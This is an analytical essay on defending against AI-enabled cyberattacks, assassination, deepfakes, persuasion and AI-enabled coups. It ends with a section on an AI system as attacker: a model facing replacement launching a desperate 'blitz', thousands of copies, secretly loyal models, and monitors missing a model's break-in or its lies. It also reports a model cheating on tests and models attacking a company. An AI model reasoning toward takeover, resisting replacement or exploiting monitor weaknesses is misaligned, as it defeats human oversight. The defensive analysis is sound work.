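| Kumari, on Anthropic's tests | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview (April 2026), on one test of exploiting browser flaws | 4 to 5 months |

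Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a free competitor, and its comparison rests on one narrow test. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. GLM-5.3 was less impressive at long attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed only three of 13 simulated multistage attacks, though it refused none and no open model had done better. The index is a broader measure, so six to seven months is probably the best single estimate.

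The gap also varies with the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test in which two open Chinese models found planted flaws in web applications at least as well as five closed American models. The result suggests that attackers targeting ordinary websites may give up very little by using a free model, though the best closed models may still be ahead, since Mythos was not among the five.

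If the head start that Mythos gave defenders lasted four to seven months from April, it would have ended between August and November 2026. Anthropic's forecast may still prove right about many companies catching up, but attackers need only one good model that they can download. Registered defenders have a lead again because they now have newer models. If the gap stays the same, they will have about half a year to deal with whatever those models find before attackers can find it with free tools. A government that trains its own models in secret might catch up sooner.

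The gap has also narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open models released during most of 2025. Open models are cheap to use. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. At about a dollar per attempt, a criminal can afford to try many small targets.

Restricting access to Mythos could not keep such abilities from attackers for long, but the short delay was useful to anyone who could act on it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in a month, and by August it could have distributed all those repairs. The delay did much less for a volunteer with a two-year backlog. Some critics go further and conclude that the restrictions were pointless. Lawfare argued in June that progress in open models had made the debate about Mythos moot, and SecureWorld's *Alert* reports similar arguments from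 a security researcher and a former designer of export controls.

### Each repair is also a clue

The head start can end much sooner for people who are slow to install patches. When a supplier publishes a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, and the changes often show where the flaw is. This used to be slow, specialised work. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or longer to be exploited.

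AI has shortened the time between a security repair and a working attack to hours. Anthropic gave Mythos 18 security repairs for Firefox, and the model produced working attacks for eight of the flaws. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026) reports that the first was ready within an hour of the repair becoming available. Firefox's developers add repairs to its public code before sending users an update, and the version containing this repair was still 18 days away. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could also turn repairs into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, so attackers no longer need a restricted model like Mythos for this.

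Firefox is one of the easier programs to defend, because it updates itself and Mozilla now issues minor updates weekly instead of monthly. To protect people who update late, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after fixing a flaw, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. This helps much less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix itself.

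Publishing a repair can therefore make some people less safe. Suppose a program runs on a million machines, and the owners of 100,000 of them will not install a repair in time. Without the repair, attackers might discover the flaw on their own, and all million machines would be exposed. With it, attackers will almost certainly find the flaw, but only the 100,000 unrepaired machines will be exposed. If attackers have a 5 percent chance of discovering the flaw on their own, the expected number of exposed machines is 50,000 without the repair and about 100,000 with it. If the chance is 50 percent, the numbers are 500,000 and about 100,000. In general, publishing reduces the expected number of exposed machines when the chance of independent discovery is greater than the share of machines that will go without the repair.

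Now that anyone can download a model that finds flaws, that chance is probably high enough to justify publishing most serious repairs. But securing shared software first leaves the owners of the 100,000 machines, who were slowest to protect themselves, worse off than before, because attackers can now easily find a flaw they might have missed.

Attackers have already automated this kind of attack. In November Google reported finding a system that used AI to study published security fixes for website software and then attacked sites that had not installed them. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that the system ran around the clock and did not need anyone to approve its attacks. Its operator seemed especially interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A person had still set the system up and chosen its purpose, so these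 were AI-enabled attacks.

Many operators cannot follow the usual advice to install repairs faster. Hitachi, which makes control systems for railways and power companies, says that systems are hard to shut down for repairs because infrastructure cannot tolerate long stoppages. A plant that stops for maintenance once a year would wait six months on average to install a repair. Even if engineers found and repaired the flaw on the first day of the head start, that wait would last about as long as the head start itself. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cites data suggesting that attackers now take less than 20 hours on average to start exploiting a flaw. The article warns that this figure may be less relevant than it looks, but the true figure would have to be far higher to help a plant that waits for months.

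### What attackers did with it

On 30 November the American agency CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents, which carry out several steps of an attack on their own, against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. It had dealt with numerous incidents but did not say how many. MeriTalk quotes the agency as saying that these tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more ways in, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit.

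If that is right, familiar precautions should still work. CISA recommended putting less equipment on the internet, repairing the riskiest flaws first, using logins that a fake website cannot steal, and dividing networks so that an intruder cannot reach everything. These steps don't require a model like Mythos, but they do require people with time to carry them out. The speed of attacks makes this harder for small organisations. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine, and few small towns have anyone watching their networks at night.

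Several of the year's best-known attacks hit small or ordinary targets. In August hackers attacked American water systems, changing the water pressure in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reports that attackers were using an AI-written script against a type of device that played a key role in these attacks. At about the same time, hackers whom the Telegraph linked to Iran broke into a British power plant, which shut down for four days without affecting the wider power supply.

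Unusual equipment used to give small waterworks some protection. A hacker had to obtain the same device or read through its manuals, which was rarely worth the effort for one small town. Experts told Sabin that AI now saves hackers much of the time this took. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic precautions at water utilities but withdrew the rule after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

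Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports a more direct test of how well AI can plan attacks on such systems. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about simulated industrial systems and asked them to plan complete attacks:

| Models tested by Frenos | Attempts that produced a workable plan |
|---|---|
| The three most successful commercial models | 89.5% to 92.9% |
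| Three other models that Frenos considered among the most advanced | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| The best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| The best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Planning an attack is much easier than carrying one out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* notes that the models received information a real attacker would have to find, and sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. In January attackers used Claude to locate the monitoring screens of a Mexican water utility but failed to reach its controls. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the low scorers lacked ability or tended to refuse.

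However, the results suggest that operators of industrial systems still have some of their head start. The best open model did much worse than the three leading models, and if open models take another six or seven months to match them, attackers could have a free tool of that quality by about the middle of 2027. That is enough time to take a waterworks' controls off the public internet, but not to replace old equipment across a whole industry.

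An attack in October hit refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets, though AI's involvement remains unconfirmed. Tom's Guide names Carrefour, Intermarché, Monoprix and Coopérative U among the affected chains. A list of critical sites would have left out all their shops, but a list of widely used components might have included the controllers. If the chains had bought them from the same few manufacturers, those manufacturers could have protected most of the shops at once with a safer design.

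This record does not prove that starting with the most important software was a mistake. Attackers may have chosen towns and shops because Apple and Microsoft had become harder to attack, in which case the programme was working for those it covered. Towns and shops may also have been chosen because they were always easy targets. Either way, improving Apple's security further would do little for a town whose water controls are open to anyone on the internet.

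### The August letter and its critics

In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter calling for a worldwide effort on cyber defence. OpenAI published the text in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories warned that AI-enabled attacks would become much more common within months, and said that security teams, especially those protecting critical infrastructure, had long been short of money and staff.

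They asked governments to pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that could not afford it, and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments AI tools and practical help using them. They asked AI companies for access to models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support. They also wanted security companies to judge progress partly by how many organisations are protected, which is a better measure than the number of flaws found. The letter's plan still amounts to selective defence, because it starts with essential services, but it directly includes the poorly funded ones that Glasswing mostly reached through their suppliers.

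Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the letter's signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. This is a serious weakness in a letter that says time is short. Many of the signatories also sell the AI and security services they want governments to buy. A software engineer who writes as jyn makes a related complaint about Glasswing and Daybreak, which did a lot of good while the companies were paying but then became products for sale. A large bank can easily afford them, but a volunteer or a small waterworks may not be able to.

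John Gallagher, of the security company Viakoo, doubts that public money will arrive in time. He told Sabin that attackers will always be faster when defence depends on annual budgets and laws that take years to pass. His objection is fair, but it applies more to new equipment and regulations than to help that a government could send within weeks. Since the letter, the White House, AI companies and security organisations have started schemes to help infrastructure operators, including Anthropic's programme for power, water and transport.

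### Where more help would do the most good

The evidence supports the decision to start with shared software in April. Very few people could use Mythos then, and giving it to Mozilla protected far more people than giving it to a single town would have. But there is now a long queue of known flaws waiting to be repaired, and free models can find more. Finding more would only lengthen the queue, so additional money would do more good if it were spent on repairing flaws and helping small operators install the repairs or manage without them.

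That help need not be very expensive. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If a specialist's visit cost $2,000, visiting them all would cost $100 million, as much as Anthropic promised its first partners in free use of Mythos. In a short visit, a specialist could take controls off the public internet, replace default passwords and make sure that somebody can run the pumps by hand. This would not provide constant monitoring, and some towns would need much more work. It might also be harder to find enough specialists than to raise the money.

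There are far too many shops, clinics and schools to visit each one, so it is better to work through their suppliers. A manufacturer can sell equipment that installs its own updates, rejects connections from strangers and returns to a safe setting when something goes wrong. A refrigeration controller that ignored any instruction to heat food to 50°C would have protected a supermarket even if its owner had never installed an update.

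## Protecting leaders, and what it does for everyone else

A bodyguard protects only one person, unlike a safer refrigeration controller, which protects every shop that installs one. A government that spends heavily on a president's safety therefore needs to show that losing the president would harm everyone else. In early 2026, foreign attacks removed the leaders of Venezuela and Iran within eight weeks of each other. The aftermath in both countries is the best recent evidence of how much a state depends on its leader.

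### Venezuela and Iran after their leaders

Shortly before two in the morning on 3 January, American forces bombed Caracas and captured President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said steel doors did not keep them out, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'*. Venezuela's defence ministry counted 83 people killed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

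The vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over two days later on the orders of the country's top court, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). Her interim mandate was for 180 days, and on the day it ran out, MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that nobody knew what would come next. Rodríguez stayed in office. In early December there was still no election date, The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reports. By then the United States had laid out the steps that should come before an election and had an oil agreement with the interim government.

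Succession kept the Venezuelan state working, but the country that removed Maduro now has great influence over it. A line of successors can prevent collapse without preventing coercion, because each successor knows the attacker could come back.

On 28 February an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, as he met his senior defence officials. *Killing Khamenei* (Usher, 2026) reports that the strike also killed the defence minister, the army's chief of staff and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's main military force. In mid-March Israel killed three more senior officials within 48 hours. One of them, Ali Larijani, had been negotiating indirectly with Washington and might have helped to end the war.

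A body of clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor on 8 March, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. Mojtaba has not appeared in public since, and observers disagree about who rules:

- Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes six men who make the largest decisions together, with nobody above them to settle disputes.
- The director of the CIA thinks the Revolutionary Guards are in charge and could remove Mojtaba if they wished, as Gulf News' *‘They are calling the shots’* reports.
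- Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, argues that Mojtaba is consolidating power by promoting hardliners close to him.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, but the Iranian state survived in all three. By November overland trade had grown, and the government had sent Washington a new proposal to end the standoff. Ordinary Iranians fared much worse. Hindustan Times reports that the economy shrank by 10 percent in a year and that the authorities carried out nearly 700 executions. War and an American blockade caused much of the economic damage, so it can't be blamed on the loss of one man. But a government can survive an attack on its leaders without doing much to protect its people.

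Very little is known about AI's part in either attack. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the American military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the Maduro operation, but Reuters could not verify this. Sources told Axios that the military had used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it, but Axios could not establish what the model did. Anthropic would not comment on specific operations. Usher attributes the Iran strike to American intelligence about Khamenei's location and does not mention AI.

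AI could plausibly help an attacker find people, since it can search phone records, camera footage and travel patterns much faster than analysts can. If searching takes little work, an attacker could track fifty officials instead of five, which would make deputies as well as presidents easier to kill.

### What the research on decapitation found

Most research on killing leaders concerns armed groups. Jenna Jordan examined about 300 cases between 1945 and 2004 in *When Heads Roll* (2009). Of the groups that lost a leader, 53 percent collapsed, compared with 70 percent of the groups that did not lose one. Large, old and religious groups were the hardest to destroy this way. In later work, Jordan argued that groups survive the loss of a leader if they have popular support and a bureaucracy, with written rules and people trained to fill each post.

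Patrick Johnston reached a different conclusion in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012). Johnston compared 118 successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders and found that governments were more likely to win, and wars more likely to end, when the attempt succeeded.

Johnston's comparison is fairer. Governments probably try hardest to kill the leaders of strong groups, which are more likely to survive anyway, but whether a particular attempt succeeds is partly luck. His study is therefore better evidence that losing a leader harms an organisation, while Jordan's is more useful for judging which organisations can survive the loss.

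Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken applied the same method to national leaders in *Hit or Miss?* (2009), using about 300 assassination attempts since 1875, of which 59 succeeded. After an autocrat was killed, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on a country's institutions, probably because democracies replace their leaders regularly and have rules for doing so.

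This suggests that a democracy gains less than an autocracy from guarding one particular person. But nearly all these assassins killed a single leader, so the studies offer little guidance about an attack that kills a president, a cabinet and most of a legislature on the same day.

### Guarding a person or spreading authority

A government can make its leader harder to kill or easier to replace. Suppose a bunker cuts an attacker's chance of killing the president to 20 percent. Now suppose the country instead has three lawful successors in different cities, and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of killing each one. The chance that all three die is only 12.5 percent, so the successors are more likely than the bunker to keep someone in charge.

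This assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. If there is a one in five chance that the attacker has hacked the phones all three use and can find and kill them all, the chance of losing everyone rises to 30 percent. Deputies are therefore valuable only if they don't share a weakness. On 28 February Iran had replacements for its dead commanders, but it had put several of its most important people in one place. The United States guards against losing everyone at once, at almost no cost, by keeping one cabinet member away when the rest of the government gathers for the president's annual address to Congress.

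American planners used both approaches during the Cold War. They built a secret bunker for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, about 400 kilometres from Washington, and kept it ready for thirty years. A Soviet missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so the bunker would have helped only if members had left the capital well before an attack. The government closed the bunker after The Washington Post revealed it in 1992.

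The Air Force prepared better for a surprise attack. From 1961 to 1990 it always had a general in the air who could take command of the nuclear forces if the headquarters on the ground were destroyed. This did not depend on any particular general. President Eisenhower also authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. In the 1980s, according to James Mann's *Rise of the Vulcans* (2004), the Reagan administration planned to send three teams to separate places, each with a cabinet member ready to serve as president, so a Soviet attack would have had to find all three.

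Delegating authority carries a serious risk, because anyone who can act without orders can also act by mistake. Hindustan Times reports that Iran's devolved chain of command would allow missile launches to continue even if senior commanders died. That may discourage another decapitation strike, but units that can fight without orders may also be hard to stop after a ceasefire. Many people can safely hold the authority to repair a power grid or close a border, but very few should have the authority to launch missiles, and it should lapse as soon as they can reach a lawful superior.

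Most countries should therefore set a clear line of succession and keep their leaders in separate locations before building deeper bunkers. These measures are also much cheaper, but they depend on subordinates being able to tell who is now in charge, and AI has made that harder.

### Forged voices

In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers ‘Bullseye and Bait’ in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns* (2025) says the recordings deceived at least five officials and three foreign ministers. That is probably an overstatement. Press reports at the time said the impostor contacted five people, three of them foreign ministers, and an American official told the Associated Press that the attempts failed.

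A video call in 2024 came closer to working. Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, spoke to someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The Cipher Brief says the caller was trying to get sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons. Cardin became suspicious of the questions and ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

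Forgers can be more convincing if they know their targets. The Cipher Brief also reports that researchers at Vanderbilt University found that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, had used AI to build psychological profiles of 117 members of Congress and 2,000 other influential Americans. GoLaxy denies that it plans to use its tools against American leaders. The researchers say the company has already sent tailored messages to opposition figures in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Cipher Brief does not identify any American vote or decision that the profiles changed.

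Such profiles may not make arguments much more convincing. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) that tailoring an argument to its reader added much less to its persuasiveness than filling it with information. A profile may be more useful for impersonation, since it can help a forger choose whom to imitate and when to call.

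### Persuading a public and persuading a president

An attacker may not need a false identity if AI can persuade people in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this, with four experiments and 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

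| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

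The advantage seems to come from volume. Unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the restricted version made about 12. False claims were roughly as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21.

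In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) changed the setting and got a very different result. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The AI could evidently persuade people who gave it their attention, but it had little opportunity to do so in ordinary use.

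Attention was also scarce in the American elections of November 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters one campaign targeted answered its AI text messages. This suggests that AI threatens public opinion less than the experiments alone would imply, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, takes a similar view. Tadepalli goes further and concludes that persuasion in experiments does not carry over to the real world. That is too strong, because a small effect on a few voters would be hard to see in election results.

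None of these studies tested a head of government. Leaders have advisers, firm positions and little time for strangers, all of which should make them harder to persuade. Knowing the subject also helps, but only somewhat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Holding office doesn't make people immune to poor reasoning either. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), by Lior Sheffer and colleagues, found that elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than ordinary citizens to persist with a failing course after investing in it.

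In other ways, leaders are easier targets than the public. Changing a policy through public opinion requires persuading many voters, but an attacker may need to persuade only the president or the aide who writes the president's briefing. An official who asks a chatbot for advice is already giving it attention, which campaigns struggle to get. A ministry might also ask about the attacker's chosen subject every day, unlike the participants in the eight-week experiment.

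Persuasion fades, but this also offers less protection when the target is a leader. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about an election a year away, but a minister could order an air strike before the effect fades.

A hostile chatbot arguing directly with a president is probably a minor danger. A compromised system that summarises intelligence for the president's whole staff would be much worse. It could mislead them by leaving things out, without having to persuade anyone, and advisers who had read the same summary might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

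### Calling back

The best defence against a forged voice does not require anyone to detect the forgery. It works like this:

1. An official who receives an unusual request ends the conversation without acting on it.
2. The official finds the supposed caller's number in a directory the ministry already holds, and ignores any contact details in the message.
3. The official calls that number and repeats the request.
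4. If the action would be hard to undo, a second official checks it separately.

The Rubio impostor used an account whose display name looked like a State Department email address. This would have fooled anyone who relied on the message to identify its sender, but calling the department would have exposed it. Calling back takes a few minutes, which is too slow for a missile attack. American presidents carry a card of codes to identify themselves to military commanders in that situation, and a forger who can copy the president's voice would still not have the card.

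The Cipher Brief also recommends common standards for forensic tools that detect fakes, and quick public corrections like Taiwan's. Corrections help against a fake speech, but a subordinate who has just received a forged order cannot wait for one.

Independent advice is the equivalent safeguard against persuasion. At least one adviser should work from the original documents instead of an AI summary, and a government that uses AI for important advice should use models from more than one company. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. A strict page limit on AI-written briefings might therefore reduce that advantage, though nobody has tested this in a government. Training may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit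 from a brief lesson about AI.

Most of these measures protect the public as well as the leader. If subordinates check an order before they obey it, a forger cannot use a minister's voice to shut down a hospital's power. Families can use the same method against fraud by agreeing on a password or calling a relative back. The public cannot adopt bunkers in the same way, and bunkers have caused much more resentment.

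### Britain's secret seats of government

In the early 1960s the British government planned to run the country from a network of secret headquarters, called Regional Seats of Government, after a nuclear attack. A commissioner at each one would have had sweeping powers over the region's survivors. In February 1963 a few anti-nuclear activists got into the one at Warren Row, near Reading, and copied papers they found there.

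They called themselves the Spies for Peace. At Easter they handed out thousands of copies of a pamphlet during the annual protest march to London from Aldermaston, where Britain designed its nuclear weapons. It gave the locations of headquarters, named people who would work in them, and described an exercise in which, by its account, British civil defence had failed. Hundreds of marchers left the route to protest at Warren Row. The police never caught the people who had broken in.

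The pamphlet objected that officials had planned for their own survival while most people had no shelter, and that unelected officials would rule whoever was left. Some of this was unfair, because somebody would have had to distribute food and organise medical care, and a region with no government would probably have lost more people.

The complaint about power was stronger. The government had good reason to hide the address of a headquarters, which an enemy could use, but much less reason to hide what the commissioners would be allowed to do, how long their powers would last and who could remove them. Voters could have judged those rules without learning where the bunkers were. American planners overlooked a similar problem. Mann reports that officials in the Reagan programme decided it would be easier to run the country after a nuclear war without reconvening Congress.

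Governments designing emergency powers for AI-enabled attacks could avoid this mistake fairly easily. They can debate and publish the powers in advance, as the Estonian doctrine proposes for cyber defence, and keep only locations and technical details secret.

### Whether safe leaders take more risks

Critics of leadership shelters also worry about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when someone else will suffer the consequences. A president who expects to survive a war in a bunker might be more willing to start one. To counter this, the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher suggested in 1981 implanting the nuclear launch codes next to a volunteer's heart, so that a president who wanted to use them would first have to kill the volunteer in person.

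The historical evidence for moral hazard is thin. The Soviet Union had far better shelters for its leaders than for its people, yet the CIA judged in 1978 that Soviet civil defences would not embolden the country to run a greater risk of nuclear attack. The agency thought Soviet leaders could not be confident that the shelters would work.

Danger may also make leaders more aggressive. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), found that leaders who feared losing power by force were more likely to start international conflicts. Usher similarly argues, about the killing of Khamenei, that leaders who think they are on a list of targets may attack first. Iran's new leaders, who have good reason to fear assassination, have also kept the Strait of Hormuz closed for months, which the elder Khamenei never did. This is weak evidence, since they were already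 at war.

These findings are consistent with each other if leaders respond differently to different kinds of danger. Leaders have a reason to avoid a war in which they would suffer along with everyone else, but they have a reason to strike early if they expect an enemy to kill them in particular. Protection against assassination should therefore make leaders less inclined to rush, while a comfortable refuge from a war that devastates everyone else could make them more reckless. Dispersing successors helps because it makes assassination less useful to an enemy without sparing the leader from the effects of a war.

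### When the leader is the threat

All these arguments depend on the danger coming from outside the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers leaders who use AI to seize power themselves. It names heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI companies as the people most likely to try, and identifies three ways advanced AI could help them.

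AI systems could be loyal to one person. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A leader who could replace them with obedient machines would no longer need their consent. Forethought imagines a crisis in which military officials buy robot soldiers and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

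AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might instruct its AI engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that person, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. A military might eventually buy such models without knowing about the loyalty.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons while their opponents had nothing comparable.

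Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all this required AI far more advanced than existed then. AI has improved a great deal since, but no country has replaced most of its soldiers with machines, so the robot army scenario remains speculative. The argument about consent still matters for selective defence, because the best reason to expect protected leaders to serve everyone else is that they depend on everyone else. If leaders came to rely on machines for labour and security, they would have less to lose by neglecting the public.

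Some measures for protecting leaders could make a coup easier. Giving the head of state exclusive use of the best AI, in the name of national security, would create one of the conditions Forethought warns about, and so would a guard force of drones that answer to one person. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, that independent experts audit AI models for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Like dispersed succession, these measures spread power among more people. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of them, so there is good reason to adopt them before anyone has a strong motive to object.

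People who favor protecting leaders can reply that a state without leaders cannot protect anyone. Haiti came close to that condition after gunmen killed President Jovenel Moïse at home in July 2021. He had just named a new prime minister, who had not yet taken office, so two men claimed to lead the government. The head of the supreme court had died of COVID-19 a few weeks before, and only ten of the thirty senators were still in office. Haiti held no election to replace Moïse in the following years, and by 2024 gangs controlled most of the capital.

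Haiti was already in deep trouble before Moïse was murdered, so the murder cannot explain everything that followed. Still, Venezuela and Iran each had a recognised successor within about a week, and Haiti did not. Better guards might have saved Moïse, but an agreed successor and a working parliament would have helped some eleven million other Haitians even if he had still been killed.

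## When the attacker is an AI system

A defender can usually guess what assassins, criminals and hostile governments want and fear. This is harder if an AI system attacks without a person directing it. It could also work in thousands of places at once, depend on the same power stations as its victims, and be a tool they already trust. Some of these differences favour selective defence and others population defence.

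### An attacker that does not fear retaliation

A government hesitates to attack a nuclear power because it could lose its cities, its army and its hold on the country. An AI system has no cities to lose, and copies of it could survive the loss of any one computer. A threat to bomb the country that hosts those computers would mainly endanger people, who might themselves be victims of the AI's attack.

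The old objection to defending cities, that it upsets mutual deterrence, therefore no longer applies. If an attacker does not fear retaliation, its victims' defences give it no reason to strike early. The case for defending missile silos first is also weaker, since the surviving missiles would have nothing useful to hit. Both points favour defending populations, but they may change little in practice because human rivals will still exist, and Russia would see no difference between an American missile shield built against AI and one built against Russia.

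An AI attacker might still hold back if it expected to fail. Buterin argued in his response to *AI 2027* that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. Suppose the AI rates complete success at 100, failure at zero and its present position at 60. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. Defences that cut that chance from 90 to 50 percent would then deter the AI, even though an attack would still succeed half the time.

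An AI in a weak position might reason differently. If its makers are about to replace it, it might rate its present position at 1, and an attack with a 2 percent chance of success would be worth attempting. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, call such an attack a "blitz". They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Imperfect defences can deter a patient AI, but a desperate one may attack anyway, so the defences have to be able to stop it.

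### Thousands of copies

A company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could therefore defeat humanity by outnumbering us, if the systems worked together. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, which together would do as much work as a million people.

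An AI system running enough copies of itself could try every target at once, so hardening some targets would not divert it to others. This favours defending whole populations, especially through shared defences such as software fixes.

But the copies need advanced chips, and most of those are in large datacentres. A government cannot guard every shop, but it could make sure that somebody at each large datacentre knows what is running there and can switch it off. Selective defence makes sense for these datacentres, provided it keeps the machines under human control as well as running.

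### Infrastructure the attacker needs

An AI attacker needs electricity to run, so it may want to keep infrastructure intact, unlike a terrorist who wants a blackout. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits until robots and automated factories can replace human workers. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens, which kill nearly everyone and leave the factories running. Hardening power stations would not protect people from such an attack and might even help the attacker. Clean air in ordinary buildings could save some people, so this kind of attacker strengthens the case for population defence.

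Until robots can maintain the grid, however, the AI also needs the people who maintain it. This gives vital workers some power over the AI, much as soldiers and civil servants have some power over a dictator. A country keeps this leverage only if its engineers can still run a power station, or shut one down, without AI. Training them to do so and keeping manual controls is a fairly cheap form of selective defence.

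An AI attacker in a hurry might not care about preserving the grid. Barten and Martin describe a blitz that includes mass cyberattacks on power, finance and communications, intended to cause enough chaos for the AI to survive and gather resources. Ordinary hardening of these systems would still be valuable against such attacks.

### Leaders the attacker would rather keep

An AI system that had a president's trust would lose a useful ally by killing the president. In *AI 2027*, the AI wins over the company that built it and then the American government, and it has no reason to harm either until people are no longer useful. A bunker does not protect a leader from being won over, and it could make the problem worse if the leader inside relied on an AI for most news of the outside world.

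This favours selective defence, but with more emphasis on protecting leaders' judgement than their bodies. Independent advisers and original documents would help, as they would against human forgers. Buterin would also give leaders an AI to spot manipulation, which might help, but Kokotajlo doubts that a trustworthy one would exist. In the scenario, the leading company's closest rival has raced just as hard and its AI is misaligned too, so American leaders would have no good reason to trust the rival's AI.

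Protecting leaders' judgement may also fail, given how persuasive AI already is. If it does, it would be important that courts, legislators and engineers could refuse the leaders' mistaken orders. A plan that gave all the protection and authority to one small group would make the AI's attack easier.

### Defences the attacker helped to build

People now use AI to write software, look for flaws in it and monitor other AI systems. An AI attacker might therefore have helped build the defences meant to stop it, and two cases from 2026 show how hard that would be to detect.

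After OpenAI's models attacked another company in July, researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to help read thousands of pages of records. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. Anthropic tested a new monitoring system on records of its own models' break-ins. The monitor missed the worst case because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the target as only a simulation. Neither case is evidence of a plan to weaken defences, but a model with such a plan could exploit the same weaknesses.

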